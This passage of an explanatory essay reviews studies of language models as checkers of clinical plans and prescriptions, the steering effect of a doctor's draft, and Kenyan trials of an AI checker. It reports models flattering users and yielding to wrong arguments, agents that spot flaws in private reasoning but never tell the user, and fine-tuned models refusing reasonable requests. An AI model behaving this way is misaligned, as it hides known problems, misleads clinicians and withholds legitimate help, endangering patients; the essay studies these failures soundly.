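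A model's performance also depends on how the case is prepared. In *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models*, Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) had models choose between open surgery and a catheter procedure for 80 patients who needed a new heart valve. When the models were given the original medical reports, the best one's agreement with the hospital's specialists was a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance. With a short physician-written summary and an extract from the guideline, the best agreement was 0.63. Most of these models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones probably handle long records better. But planning includes finding the relevant facts in a long record, and a benchmark that supplies a summarized case doesn't test that skill.

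### How well models check orders and prescriptions

The most detailed test with planted errors is *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, which covers the actions of AI agents rather than clinicians' plans. The agents looked up results and ordered drugs, tests and referrals in a simulated hospital record system. The study used 193 correct runs and 416 altered copies, each with one fault. Six open models judged every run separately. The table shows the share of faults they caught by majority vote. It also includes the benchmark's own grader, which compares results with reference answers, and a program that checks each step against fixed rules.

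| Fault | Runs | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of six judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Order ignores a laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
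| Agent reports an order it never placed | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All faults | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader accepted all 38 runs that skipped a laboratory check, because the final order was still right. Skipping the check is still unsafe, just as it is unsafe for a doctor to prescribe potassium without looking at the patient's potassium level, even if the dose turns out to be right. The judges and the rule-based checker tended to miss different faults, so together they caught 97% of all faults.

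Judges that saw the full record wrongly flagged 6% of correct runs on average. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of correct runs and could not tell correct runs from faulty ones. This test can't show the checker's false alarms, because a run counted as correct only if the checker passed it.

The 95% detection rate for skipped checks, which seems at odds with models' weakness with omissions, is partly due to the judges' tendency to flag correct runs too. For this kind of fault, the average judge flagged faulty runs at most 74 percentage points more often than the correct originals. Since the judges flagged 95% of the faulty runs, they must also have flagged at least 21% of the originals. A skipped check is also easier to think of than most missing steps, because when an order depends on a laboratory result, it is fairly obvious that somebody should have looked the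 result up.

Studies of prescriptions for real patients report even higher detection. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-OSS-120B the coded health records of 277 patients in north-west England and asked it to find medication problems and propose remedies. An experienced clinician graded its answers. The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem. It also flagged 12 of the 71 who didn't, a false-alarm rate of 17%.

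It did much worse at saying what was wrong. It identified every problem correctly for 121 of the 206 patients, and for 71 of those (34% of the 206) it also proposed a fully appropriate remedy. This is the closest thing in medicine to direct evidence that judging is easier than planning, because the model, the patients and the clinician were the same throughout. But some of the drop comes from the scoring, because the model only has to be right about one thing to notice that a patient has a problem, while the later stages require it to be right about everything.

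The detection figures also overstate the model's performance. The clinician saw the model's answer before forming a view and so may have been inclined to agree with it. When the researchers ran the model again, it flagged 37% of the patients it had first cleared.

Only 14% of the model's failures were factual errors. Usually it had the rule right but misapplied it to the patient or the practice. A frail 80-year-old woman had stopped taking four heart drugs nine months earlier, and the model recommended restarting all of them. Another patient took two strengths of the blood-pressure drug ramipril, and the model recommended stopping the lower strength as a duplicate. She needed both because no single tablet contains her dose.

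Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, tested a small model, Qwen3-14B, on 213 prescriptions from a hospital in Shanghai. They gave the model the package leaflet for each drug. It flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions and 15 of the 151 appropriate ones. Two junior pharmacists working without the model flagged 34 of the inappropriate prescriptions and 9 of the appropriate ones.

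In 51 of the 62 cases, the drug didn't suit the recorded diagnosis, an error a model can detect by comparing the prescription with the leaflet. None of the cases involved a dangerous interaction or a confirmed contraindication, so the perfect score doesn't show whether the model would have flagged amoxicillin prescribed to a patient allergic to penicillin.

Huang, Sun and Liu (2026) got far lower figures in *Performance of large language models in prescription review*. They gave five chatbots 100 prescriptions from a Chinese pharmacists' competition, with 270 known problems. ChatGPT, running the small model GPT-4o mini, found 45% of the problems, and Kimi, the best, found 70%. On average, the chatbots caught 68% of the contraindications. They caught only 10% of the missing allergy tests, but the set contained just two of these, so that was one success in ten tries across the five chatbots.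 The researchers left false alarms out of the score.

These results conflict with the perfect scores less than they seem to, because the studies gave credit for different things. Huang and colleagues gave credit for each problem that a chatbot named with the right reason, whereas the English and Shanghai studies gave credit for flagging the patient or the prescription at all. Suppose a prescription has three problems and a model finds each one 60% of the time, independently of the others. It will find at least one problem in 94% of prescriptions like this (1 − 0.4³). A doctor who reviews the whole prescription whenever the model flags it would be fairly well served, but one who fixes only the problems it names would leave 40% of the problems in place on average.

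Results look weaker when both missed errors and false alarms are counted. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* reports that a pharmacist working with a model did best on 91 prescribing errors, with a recall of 61% and a precision of 57%.

### Why the two sets of results don't settle the question

These results reveal little about whether models check treatment plans better than they write them, because different pairs of figures support opposite conclusions. The 100% detection in England favors checking when compared with the worst model at writing plans, which risked severe harm in 24.6% of cases. But the best model at writing plans avoided that risk in 97% of cases, while five chatbots missed at least 30% of the problems in prescriptions.

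The studies used different kinds of cases. Wu and colleagues used questions that were hard enough for a primary-care doctor to ask a specialist, and Bokov and colleagues used hospital cases notable enough to be published in a journal. Most of the checking studies used ordinary prescriptions, which are only one part of a plan. Hardly any of this evidence covers a clinician's whole plan, including tests and follow-up, although that is what a doctor would paste into the model.

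The standards also differ. Panels of three physicians decided in advance what the specialist questions required, while a single clinician who had already seen the model's answer marked the English reviews. A model writing a plan has to get dozens of actions right and can fail a case with one serious omission, whereas a model checking a plan can pass by noticing one problem out of several. The checkers were also mostly small or open models, a generation or more behind the best writers. The strongest current models would probably do better as checkers than these figures suggest, but that is a guess.

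Wu and colleagues came closest to a matched comparison. They had one model write a plan and either the same model or a different one review and revise it, then scored the results on the same cases with the same ratings. Revising another model's plan worked better than revising its own, by 2.6 percentage points on average, which agrees with Lu and colleagues' findings in mathematics and other subjects. But review didn't always help, and its benefit depended mostly on how strong the last model to revise the plan was.

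This experiment can't separate checking from writing because its outcome is another plan. A strong reviewer could ignore the draft, write its own plan, and raise the score without finding a single error.

### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would use the same patients, model and expert panel for both tasks. Doctors would first write plans for, say, 200 patients, using the patients' unedited, unpublished records. For each patient, the panel would list the necessary actions, the harmful ones and the acceptable alternatives, and then mark the doctors' plan against that list. The panel would have to finish before anyone saw the model's work, to avoid the bias in the English study.

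In one arm, the model would get the record and write a plan. In the other, in a separate conversation, it would get the record and the doctor's plan, say whether the plan was safe to follow, and list what was wrong with it. It would not see the panel's list in either arm. Both answers would have the same word limit, since a longer answer covers more points. The panel would mark the model's plans blind, mixed in with the doctors'.

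The trick is to score the two arms on the same errors. Suppose the doctors' plans leave out 100 actions that their patients needed. For each one, the researchers would ask whether the model included the action in its own plan, and whether it pointed out that the doctor's plan lacked it. The results might look like this:

| | Model points out the gap | Model doesn't point it out |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own plan includes the action | 35 | 35 |
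| Model's own plan lacks it | 15 | 15 |

Here the model supplies 70 of the actions missing from the doctor's plan when it writes its own plan, but only 50 when it checks the doctor's. The 35 in the top right are actions it included in its own plan but did not flag as missing from the doctor's, so lack of knowledge does not explain why it missed them. If the top-right and bottom-left numbers were swapped, reading the doctor's plan would have helped the model supply actions it omits when writing its own.

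The researchers would do the same for harmful actions in the doctors' plans, checking whether the model objected to each one and whether its own plan included the same action. A plan can avoid a particular wrong drug by luck because there are many other drugs to choose from, but an objection to that drug has to be deliberate. So the researchers would also have to count how often the model's plans contained any harmful actions.

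Researchers would also need to count false alarms, meaning objections that the panel rejects, and unnecessary actions in the model's plans. Otherwise, a model could score well on writing plans by ordering every available test.

The separate conversations matter because reading the doctor's draft may change the plan the model writes.

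## How a user's draft changes what the model says

When a doctor shows a model her draft before asking for its own plan, the draft gives the model information, such as a diagnosis it might otherwise have left out. The draft also biases the model's plan toward what she wrote. If she is right, the two effects are hard to tell apart because both make the model's plan more accurate. But the bias may also lead the model to omit something she missed.

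### The same cases with and without a doctor's reasoning

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured these effects on 61 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Models read about a patient, then wrote a ranked list of three to seven possible diagnoses and a list of next steps, such as tests and consultations. The researchers used eight models, some at several reasoning settings, which made 21 configurations. They ran each one 20 times per case in three conditions:

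- The model saw only the case.
- It also saw expert reasoning, which consisted of the diagnoses that the journal's clinicians had considered, including the correct one, and the steps that led them to it.
- It saw misleading reasoning instead, with the correct diagnosis removed from the list and three to six next steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest, nearly all of them potentially harmful.

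The instructions told the models to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician, but did not ask them whether the clinician's reasoning was sound. The results therefore show how a draft affects the plan a model writes, but do not measure how well a model judges the draft.

The models borrowed from the expert's reasoning although they were told to be independent. Their next steps included at least three of the expert's in 53.8% of runs when they saw that reasoning, compared with 20.3% when they didn't. Lopez and colleagues call this *content steering*, the shift of a model's own analysis toward a user's draft, beyond what it would have said alone. The comparison is needed because a model and an expert will often recommend the same blood test independently.

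Some models included far more of the expert's next steps than others did. The share that appeared in an average answer rose by 53 percentage points for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but by only 7 for Gemini 3 Pro at high reasoning. GPT-4o was just as easy to steer with 67 sets of diagnoses and next steps that real clinicians had written in an earlier study. The share of its runs that included at least three of the clinicians' next steps rose from 12.6% to 75.2%.

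### Better reasoning or copying?

Expert reasoning raised the share of runs that listed the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and all 21 configurations improved. Misleading reasoning lowered that share by 5.4 points on average.

The gain doesn't prove that the models reasoned better, because the expert's list contained the answer. Suppose a model finds the correct diagnosis in 70% of cases by itself. In the other cases, it copies diagnoses from the expert's list without checking them against the symptoms, and includes the correct one two-thirds of the time. It now lists the correct diagnosis in 90% of cases, a gain of 20 points from copying alone. A model could also use the list properly, by rereading the patient's symptoms with an overlooked disease in mind. Lopez and colleagues think that both happened and that their design can't separate them. Comparing how often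 models adopt right and wrong diagnoses from the same list would partly test this, since a model that copied without checking would adopt both at the same rate.

The gain is also less useful to the doctor than it seems. It occurs only when her list already contains the right diagnosis, so she learns nothing new when the model repeats it. The model's ranking may still help her choose among her candidates, since expert reasoning also made models more likely to rank the correct diagnosis first. The loss occurs when her list lacks the diagnosis, which is when she most needs the model. These results give her no reason to show the model her list first if she wants to know what she has missed.

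The loss averaged 5.4 points but varied widely between models. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, Llama 3.3 70B lost 17.2, the version of Qwen3 that answers directly lost 11.7, and GPT-5 with reasoning switched off lost 10.4. None of these four reasoned before answering, and together they account for about 60% of the total loss. The other 17 configurations lost about 2.6 points on average, and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

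Today's reasoning models may therefore be harder to mislead than the average suggests. But the test was mild, because the misleading list left out the correct diagnosis without arguing against it. Some models may also have seen the published cases in training, which would have helped them give the right answer despite the list.

Models often supplied the diagnosis that the misleading list omitted. Even GPT-5 without reasoning included it in 65.1% of runs after reading that list. Models usually do much worse when asked to review a list for gaps, as the tests with missing words showed. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but asking for a new list may reveal omissions better than asking what a draft lacks.

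### Repeating harmful steps

Clinicians rated how badly each misleading next step could harm the patient. The table shows the share of the 246 harmful steps that the models repeated in at least one of 20 runs. The last column includes only steps that a model repeated in more than half of its runs.

| Possible harm | Number of steps | GPT-4o | GPT-5, high reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | Average of all 21 | Average, repeated in most runs |
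|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 59 | 89.8% | 59.3% | 39.0% | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 99 | 87.9% | 48.5% | 34.3% | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 61 | 90.2% | 37.7% | 31.1% | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 27 | 77.8% | 25.9% | 11.1% | 32.1% | 5.3% |

Most models repeated dangerous steps less often than mild ones, but GPT-4o made little distinction.

The unfiltered figures overstate the draft's effect, because models sometimes recommend a harmful step even without the draft. Gemini 3 Pro repeated 39% of the mildly harmful steps at least once, but the misleading reasoning raised the share of harmful steps in its average answer by no more than about half a percentage point, so it would probably have suggested most of them anyway. The increase for GPT-4o was 34 percentage points.

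Lopez and colleagues propose the method in the last column as a remedy. A hospital's system could ask the model the same question many times and keep only the recommendations that appear in most of the answers. This filter kept 73.1% of the expert's helpful steps, so it removes more bad advice than good.

However, the comparison overstates the benefit of filtering by vote. A harmful step that appears in 2 of 20 runs counts fully in the unfiltered column, but a doctor who asks once has only a 10% chance of seeing it. Voting removes occasional errors like this one but makes frequent ones certain to appear. A harmful step that appears in 12 of 20 runs always passes the filter, although a single answer would omit it 40% of the time.

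### Steering and sycophancy

*Sycophancy* means agreeing with a user to please them, whether or not they are right. The doctor can notice a model's praise for her plan and discount it, but she can't see content steering, because the model repeats her own harmful step in a list it presents as independent analysis.

A draft can also steer a model that has no tendency to please the user. *Check My Work?* (2025) found that when a student mentioned one of the options in a multiple-choice question, models became more likely to choose it, however implausible it was. The paper attributes this to sycophancy, but the option's presence in the text might have the same effect.

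Moving toward a user's view isn't always a fault. When the user is a doctor who has examined the patient, her opinion is evidence. In *SycEval*, a test of older models on mathematics and medical questions, giving way to the user led to a right answer in 43.5% of cases and a wrong one in 14.7%. A good adviser would be easier to persuade of a right answer than a wrong one, and Lopez and colleagues also tested this. They asked models for a final diagnosis, then argued for the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong and for a plausible incorrect one if it was right.

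| Model | Gave up a wrong diagnosis after a correct argument | Gave up the right diagnosis after a wrong argument |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3, answering directly | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, reasoning off | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, reasoning on | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |
| Qwen3, reasoning first | 11.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o nearly always switches to the doctor's diagnosis, so its agreement is almost no evidence that she is right. GPT-5 with reasoning rarely switches, but it does so roughly four times as often when her argument is correct as when it is wrong. A switch is therefore some evidence that she is right, but switches are so rare that a refusal is little evidence that she is wrong.

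GPT-5 without reasoning accepted a wrong diagnosis more often when the user gave reasons for it (45.7%) than when the user only asserted it (16.5%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite, accepting it 42.9% of the time with reasons and 73.9% without. A doctor therefore can't assume that explaining a diagnosis will make a model more or less critical of it.

### Telling the model that the draft may be wrong

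Adding a warning is another remedy, and it takes less computation than asking 20 times. Lopez and colleagues tested three versions with GPT-5 (reasoning off), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In the first, the user wrote "I am not confident in my reasoning"; in the second, the system's standing instructions described the user as inexperienced; and the third combined the two. All three versions recovered the correct diagnoses that misleading reasoning had made the models miss, but they were less effective at returning those diagnoses to first place.

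The warnings didn't reduce the benefit of expert reasoning, so a doctor who doesn't know in advance whether her draft is misleading can add the warning sentence every time.

Across the three models, the warnings cut the share of mildly harmful steps that a model repeated at least once from 53.1% to 20.7%. The share for potentially fatal steps fell less, from 29.6% to 23.5%. GPT-5 repeated 11 of the 27 potentially fatal steps without a warning and between 10 and 14 with one. These numbers are too small to show that any warning made GPT-5 worse, but a hospital shouldn't rely on a warning in the prompt to stop the most dangerous advice.

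Expressing doubt can also make a model more agreeable. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as whether to call a cat Luna or Willow, and allowed only "yes" or "no" answers. Models agreed 27.3 percentage points more often with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" than with the same sentence ending in "right?".

Many newer models agree with the user less often when asked "right?" than when asked a neutral question. For Claude Fable 5, the difference was 32 points. But a user's stated choice still influences them. When the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Parikh concludes that the newer models are reacting to the form of the question rather than to the user's wish for approval.

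Parikh's results may not contradict the success of the warnings, because neither cat name is wrong and a "yes" to "maybe?" can mean "possibly". When a question has one correct answer, a suggestion seems to influence the model less if the user sounds unsure. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 14 open models 42,000 factual questions, with right or wrong suggestions worded in 21 ways. Suggestions from a user who was "not very sure" changed the answers least. The doctor's question about a safe drug is closer to these factual questions. A scientist who asks whether her idea is worth a year's work is closer to the cat owner, so sounding tentative may not keep the model from just agreeing with her.

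### Confidence, rank and authorship

Other details of wording also matter. In Seo and colleagues' test, the models answered 57% of questions correctly without a suggestion, but 28% when the user presented a wrong answer as a shared opinion ("We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?"). Attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert lowered accuracy by 16 points. *SWAY* (2026) cites experiments in which models were more sycophantic toward statements than questions. So the doctor would do better to ask "Is amoxicillin suitable for this patient?" than to write "We've decided on amoxicillin."

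The effect of the user's credentials is less clear. Seo and colleagues found that accuracy differed by at most two points between users who claimed to be experts and users who claimed not to be. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) also found that claimed expertise had little effect, though "I believe" swayed models more than "they believe". *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) disputes this, arguing that labels such as "advanced" describe skill but carry no social authority, and that models do defer according to recognised medical ranks, from first-year student to board-certified physician. If so, a senior doctor who mentions her position may get less criticism than a student with the same draft.

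There is little direct evidence on whether a model judges a plan more favorably when the user claims to have written it. *Syco-bench* tests this by attributing an idea either to the user or to someone else, and reports that models differ substantially. A model's score on this test is only weakly related to its scores on the benchmark's other flattery tests, so a model that rarely flatters in one way may do so in another.

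More studies have named a third party as the author, and their results conflict. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), the model Qwen2.5-VL gave papers an average score of 7.43 without author names, 7.44 with prestigious ones and 7.38 with obscure ones. The names didn't affect how many errors it found, and a second model gave similar results. But the University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* describes a study in which models judged identical texts differently once a source was named, and showed a strong bias against Chinese authors.

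Labels can also matter when the named author is a model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that models scored work 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when it was labelled as their own, regardless of who had produced it. The University of Zurich suggests running an evaluation twice, with and without the source. For a treatment plan, it is simpler to leave out the author's name.

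Information about the author can change the content of feedback as well as the score. *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback* (Tan, 2026) reports that four models gave different feedback on student writing when given information about the student's identity, learning needs or motivation. Some of these differences may be useful, since a first-year medical student needs more explanation than a consultant. But both need to be told if their treatment plan overlooks a patient's penicillin allergy.

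A model's praise is a poor guide to a plan's quality. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models praised users more than their contributions deserved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning but only 0.3% of replies about chemistry questions. Research plans, like moral arguments, have no answer key, so models may overpraise them too.

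A model can also praise a plan and still report its flaws, or be polite without conceding. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) found that rewriting people's replies to sound more receptive raised the replies' scores for *social sycophancy*, which Cheng, Yu and colleagues define as excessive protection of a user's self-image. It is therefore more useful to check which objections a reply contains than how warm it sounds.

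### When nobody asks for an evaluation

In most of these tests, the user asked for the model's opinion, but people also paste in a plan and ask the model to format it, finish it or carry it out. Li and colleagues found that models were best at pointing out direct contradictions between two stated facts, and worst at pointing out errors when they had to continue a partial solution that already contained one. A request to finish a draft resembles the harder task, because the model has to build on any faulty step in the draft.

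In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested how language models respond to requests that make no medical sense. They used 50 drugs whose brand and generic names the models could match almost perfectly, and wrote requests that treated the two names as different drugs. For example, a request might ask the model to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is the same drug. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each complied with all 50 requests.

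When told it could refuse, GPT-4 rejected 32 of the 50 requests. When also prompted to recall the facts about the drugs first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each rejected 47 and gave the right reason, so they already had the necessary knowledge.

Chen and colleagues also trained two smaller models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, on 300 illogical requests paired with suitable refusals. GPT-4o mini then rejected all 100 illogical requests about cancer drugs, up from 12 before training. But it complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and Llama 3 8B complied with 12. The researchers don't consider this over-rejection because the models explained their refusals, but a doctor who needed the letter would still have been wrongly refused.

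Newer models object to flawed requests more often, though not reliably. In a benchmark covered by The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted nonsensical requests at least half the time until late 2025, when Claude models began to object to more than 70% of them. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* reports that GPT-5.2 at high reasoning still accepted 36% of contradictory mathematics problems.

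Plausible mistakes mislead models more easily than nonsense does. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a wrong suggestion, such as a mistaken guess about where a bug was, to tasks for AI agents. The original task stayed the same, and the agents were free to ignore the suggestion. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 90.0% to 75.5% on a set of software bugs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 67.4% to 36.0% on command-line tasks. Some agents also later treated the user's suggestion as their own hypothesis, which is much like content steering.

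A general warning about misleading suggestions removed Gemini 3.7 Flash's losses on command-line tasks but left most of its losses on software bugs. Naming the exact false suggestion worked better in most tests, but a user can do that only if they already know it is false.

### Why a model stays silent

A request shapes what counts as a good reply. If the doctor asks what is wrong with her plan, the natural reply is a list of faults, but if she asks for a letter to the patient, the allergy becomes an obstacle to finishing the letter. Li and colleagues suggest that training encourages this, because developers mostly reward complete answers to sound questions.

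In one of their examples, a problem says that a skein holds 364 yards of yarn and that Mariah used a quarter of a skein. That would be 91 yards, but the problem also says she used 182. DeepSeek-R1 noted the contradiction several times in its reasoning and eventually decided to ignore the quarter. Its answer used 182 yards without mentioning the contradiction.

Other models may also run into flaws without pointing them out. On the easier problems, o3-mini's answers were nearly four times as long when the problem contained a flaw, which suggests that it often ran into the flaw. But across the whole benchmark, it pointed out only 14.4% of the flaws when it wasn't asked to check for them.

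Wu and colleagues measured this silence in simulated customer-service conversations by comparing agents' private reasoning with what they told the customer. On average, agents identified the flaw in the customer's suggestion, or the rule against it, in their reasoning in 92.1% of conversations. In 23% to 34% of those conversations, depending on the Gemini model, the agent never told the customer. Agents therefore failed to object more often because they stayed silent about a problem than because they missed it. But these agents had a written policy to check requests against, which made problems easier to notice than they would be in a doctor's draft.

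The same thing happens in long projects. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that AI agents used to verify an operating system sometimes already had information about a substantial problem but mentioned it only when explicitly asked.

### Which should come first?

Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's analysis first, at least from models whose answers shift easily toward a user's draft. The doctor gives the model the facts about her patient and reads its plan before she shows it hers. Because the model hasn't seen her draft, any agreement counts as a second opinion, and its plan may contain something she forgot. But she doesn't get a critique of her own plan, so she has to compare the two herself, and some differences will only be reasonable alternatives. She may also lean toward the model's plan after reading it, an effect that trials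 with clinicians can measure.

A user who shows the model her draft first gives it everything she has worked out and gets an answer that fits her plan, but she can't tell whether the model agrees with the plan or is just repeating it. This order is safest when something other than the model will expose a mistake. In *XYEval*, agents told to follow the wrong suggestion still fixed 50% to 61% of the software bugs, because they could run tests and see that the suggestion didn't work. Showing the draft first is riskier with a treatment plan, which can't be tested this way before the patient takes the drug.

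The doctor can also show the draft and ask only for objections. The model then doesn't write its own plan, so it can't repeat her harmful step in one, and the explicit request leads it to use knowledge it might otherwise leave unused. But asking for faults encourages false alarms, and a reviewer working through her draft may still overlook what the draft leaves out. Lopez and colleagues didn't test this order, so the evidence for it comes from studies of other tasks.

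The first and third orders complement each other if she uses separate conversations. In one, she gives only the facts and asks for a plan, which may reveal omissions. In the other, she supplies her draft without saying whose it is, adds that it may be wrong, and asks what would make it unsafe. The researchers who verified the operating system also found it useful to start agents from scratch, because this often exposed hidden assumptions that had been delaying their work. If she only wants the letter to the patient, she can ask for objections first, address them, and then have the model write the letter.

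## Trials in which professionals receive AI feedback on their own plans

A sound objection to a treatment plan helps the patient only if the doctor acts on it and the change matters. The doctor treating the man with pneumonia might dismiss a warning about amoxicillin because the last few were groundless, or accept a bad suggestion because it sounds authoritative. Accuracy scores don't measure how professionals respond to advice, so researchers have to watch them use it.

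Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany, and nine described using AI to verify assessments they had already formed. One said they "really just want it confirmed". Not every trial tests this use specifically, because some give doctors a chatbot that they may ask to write a plan, check one, or look up a dose.

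### A checker that reads the clinician's notes

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested AI checking in everyday practice. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, practitioners with three years of medical training who provide much of Kenya's primary care. In February 2024, Penda gave these officers a tool that commented on a patient's record when they clicked a button. The officers used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice, so Penda rebuilt it to run automatically.

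The new version, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o. Whenever an officer finishes a part of the record, such as the history, diagnosis or prescription, the tool sends the model everything written so far and asks it to look for problems. A green tick means the model found none. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red warning pops up, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing but can leave the plan unchanged. If the pneumonia patient's doctor worked at Penda and had recorded the allergy, she should get a red warning soon after entering amoxicillin.

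This tests the evaluation of a supplied plan, although the warnings also suggest what to do instead. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda had randomly given about half of the officers access to the tool. The tool ran silently for the other officers, so the researchers could see which warnings those officers would have received. A panel of 108 physicians, who knew nothing about the tool, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in it.

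During the main seven weeks, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, which implies that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 50%.

Some of that improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care, because the physicians saw only the records, and officers with the tool wrote longer ones. For example, an officer who always told patients when to come back, but started recording it only after a warning, would seem to have improved. Also, when two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether the treatment contained an error was only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.22).

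Showing the warnings achieved little on its own. At first, officers with the tool left 35–40% of visits with an unresolved red warning, about the same share as officers who couldn't see the warnings. Penda then made the tool faster, coached the officers, and told each of them how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% in their group and stayed at about 40% in the other. Treatment errors were 4% lower in the group with the tool during the first month, which could be chance, and 13% lower afterwards.

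The officers also seem to have learned from the warnings. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers who could see the warnings, but did not fall among the others.

A green tick was weak evidence that a plan was sound. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red warning about treatment, but also in 34% of those that ended with a green tick. In one safety report, the tool did not suggest an alternative to a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. In other reports, it could not have helped because the officer had not entered the necessary details.

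### Fewer errors, but no clear benefit to patients

A second study tested whether the tool made patients healthier. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The study counted treatment as failed if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants telephoned the patients, and physicians who didn't know which officers had the tool judged the reported events.

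Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The best estimate is therefore that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the result is also compatible with no effect.

As in the first study, the plans looked better with the tool. Physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a higher rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high when the tool was used. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents, not counting the cost of building the tool and training people to use it.

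Better plans might not produce visibly healthier patients, partly because most errors do little harm in the short term. In the first study, about 57% of visits without the tool contained a treatment error, but only 4.3% of the patients who answered a follow-up call eight days later weren't feeling better. If treatment errors explained all of those cases, and the tool prevented 13% of errors that were as harmful as the rest, the share would fall only to about 3.8%. It would fall by less if some patients would have stayed unwell anyway. The study reported 3.8% with the tool, but a difference that small could easily be chance, and about 60% of patients hadn't answered the call.

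The trial was also too small to detect such a change. Its designers planned for the tool to halve the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold, a trial needs roughly

patients per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates in the two groups. The designers multiplied the number of patients by 1.5, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. If the tool cut failures by 13%, from 2.0% to 1.74%, a trial would need about 64,000 patients per group, or 128,000 in total. Agweyu and colleagues also cite simulations in which detecting modest differences in rare events, such as hospital admissions and deaths, took more than 100,000 patients.

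Officers often acted on only part of the advice. Physicians reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians thought the officer's response was unjustified in 71.6% of cases, so many of the partial responses must have been unjustified too. For example, an officer might replace the amoxicillin but not tell the patient what to do if he gets worse.

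During the first study, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after the tool had issued several red warnings, including advice to give oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw the warnings, because red warnings did not yet display reliably.

Some measures of patient outcomes may make good care look worse. In the first study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients may be more satisfied when they get the antibiotic they expected. A patient who was rightly refused an antibiotic and came back with the same cough could count as a treatment failure in the trial.

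The comparison group may also have benefited from the tool. Officers in the same clinic could discuss cases. The trial also began four days after the first study ended, so any officers who had used the tool in that study and then lost access may have kept the habits they learned.

Neither Kenyan study compared the officers with the model working alone, so the results don't show whether the combination was better than the model.

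### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

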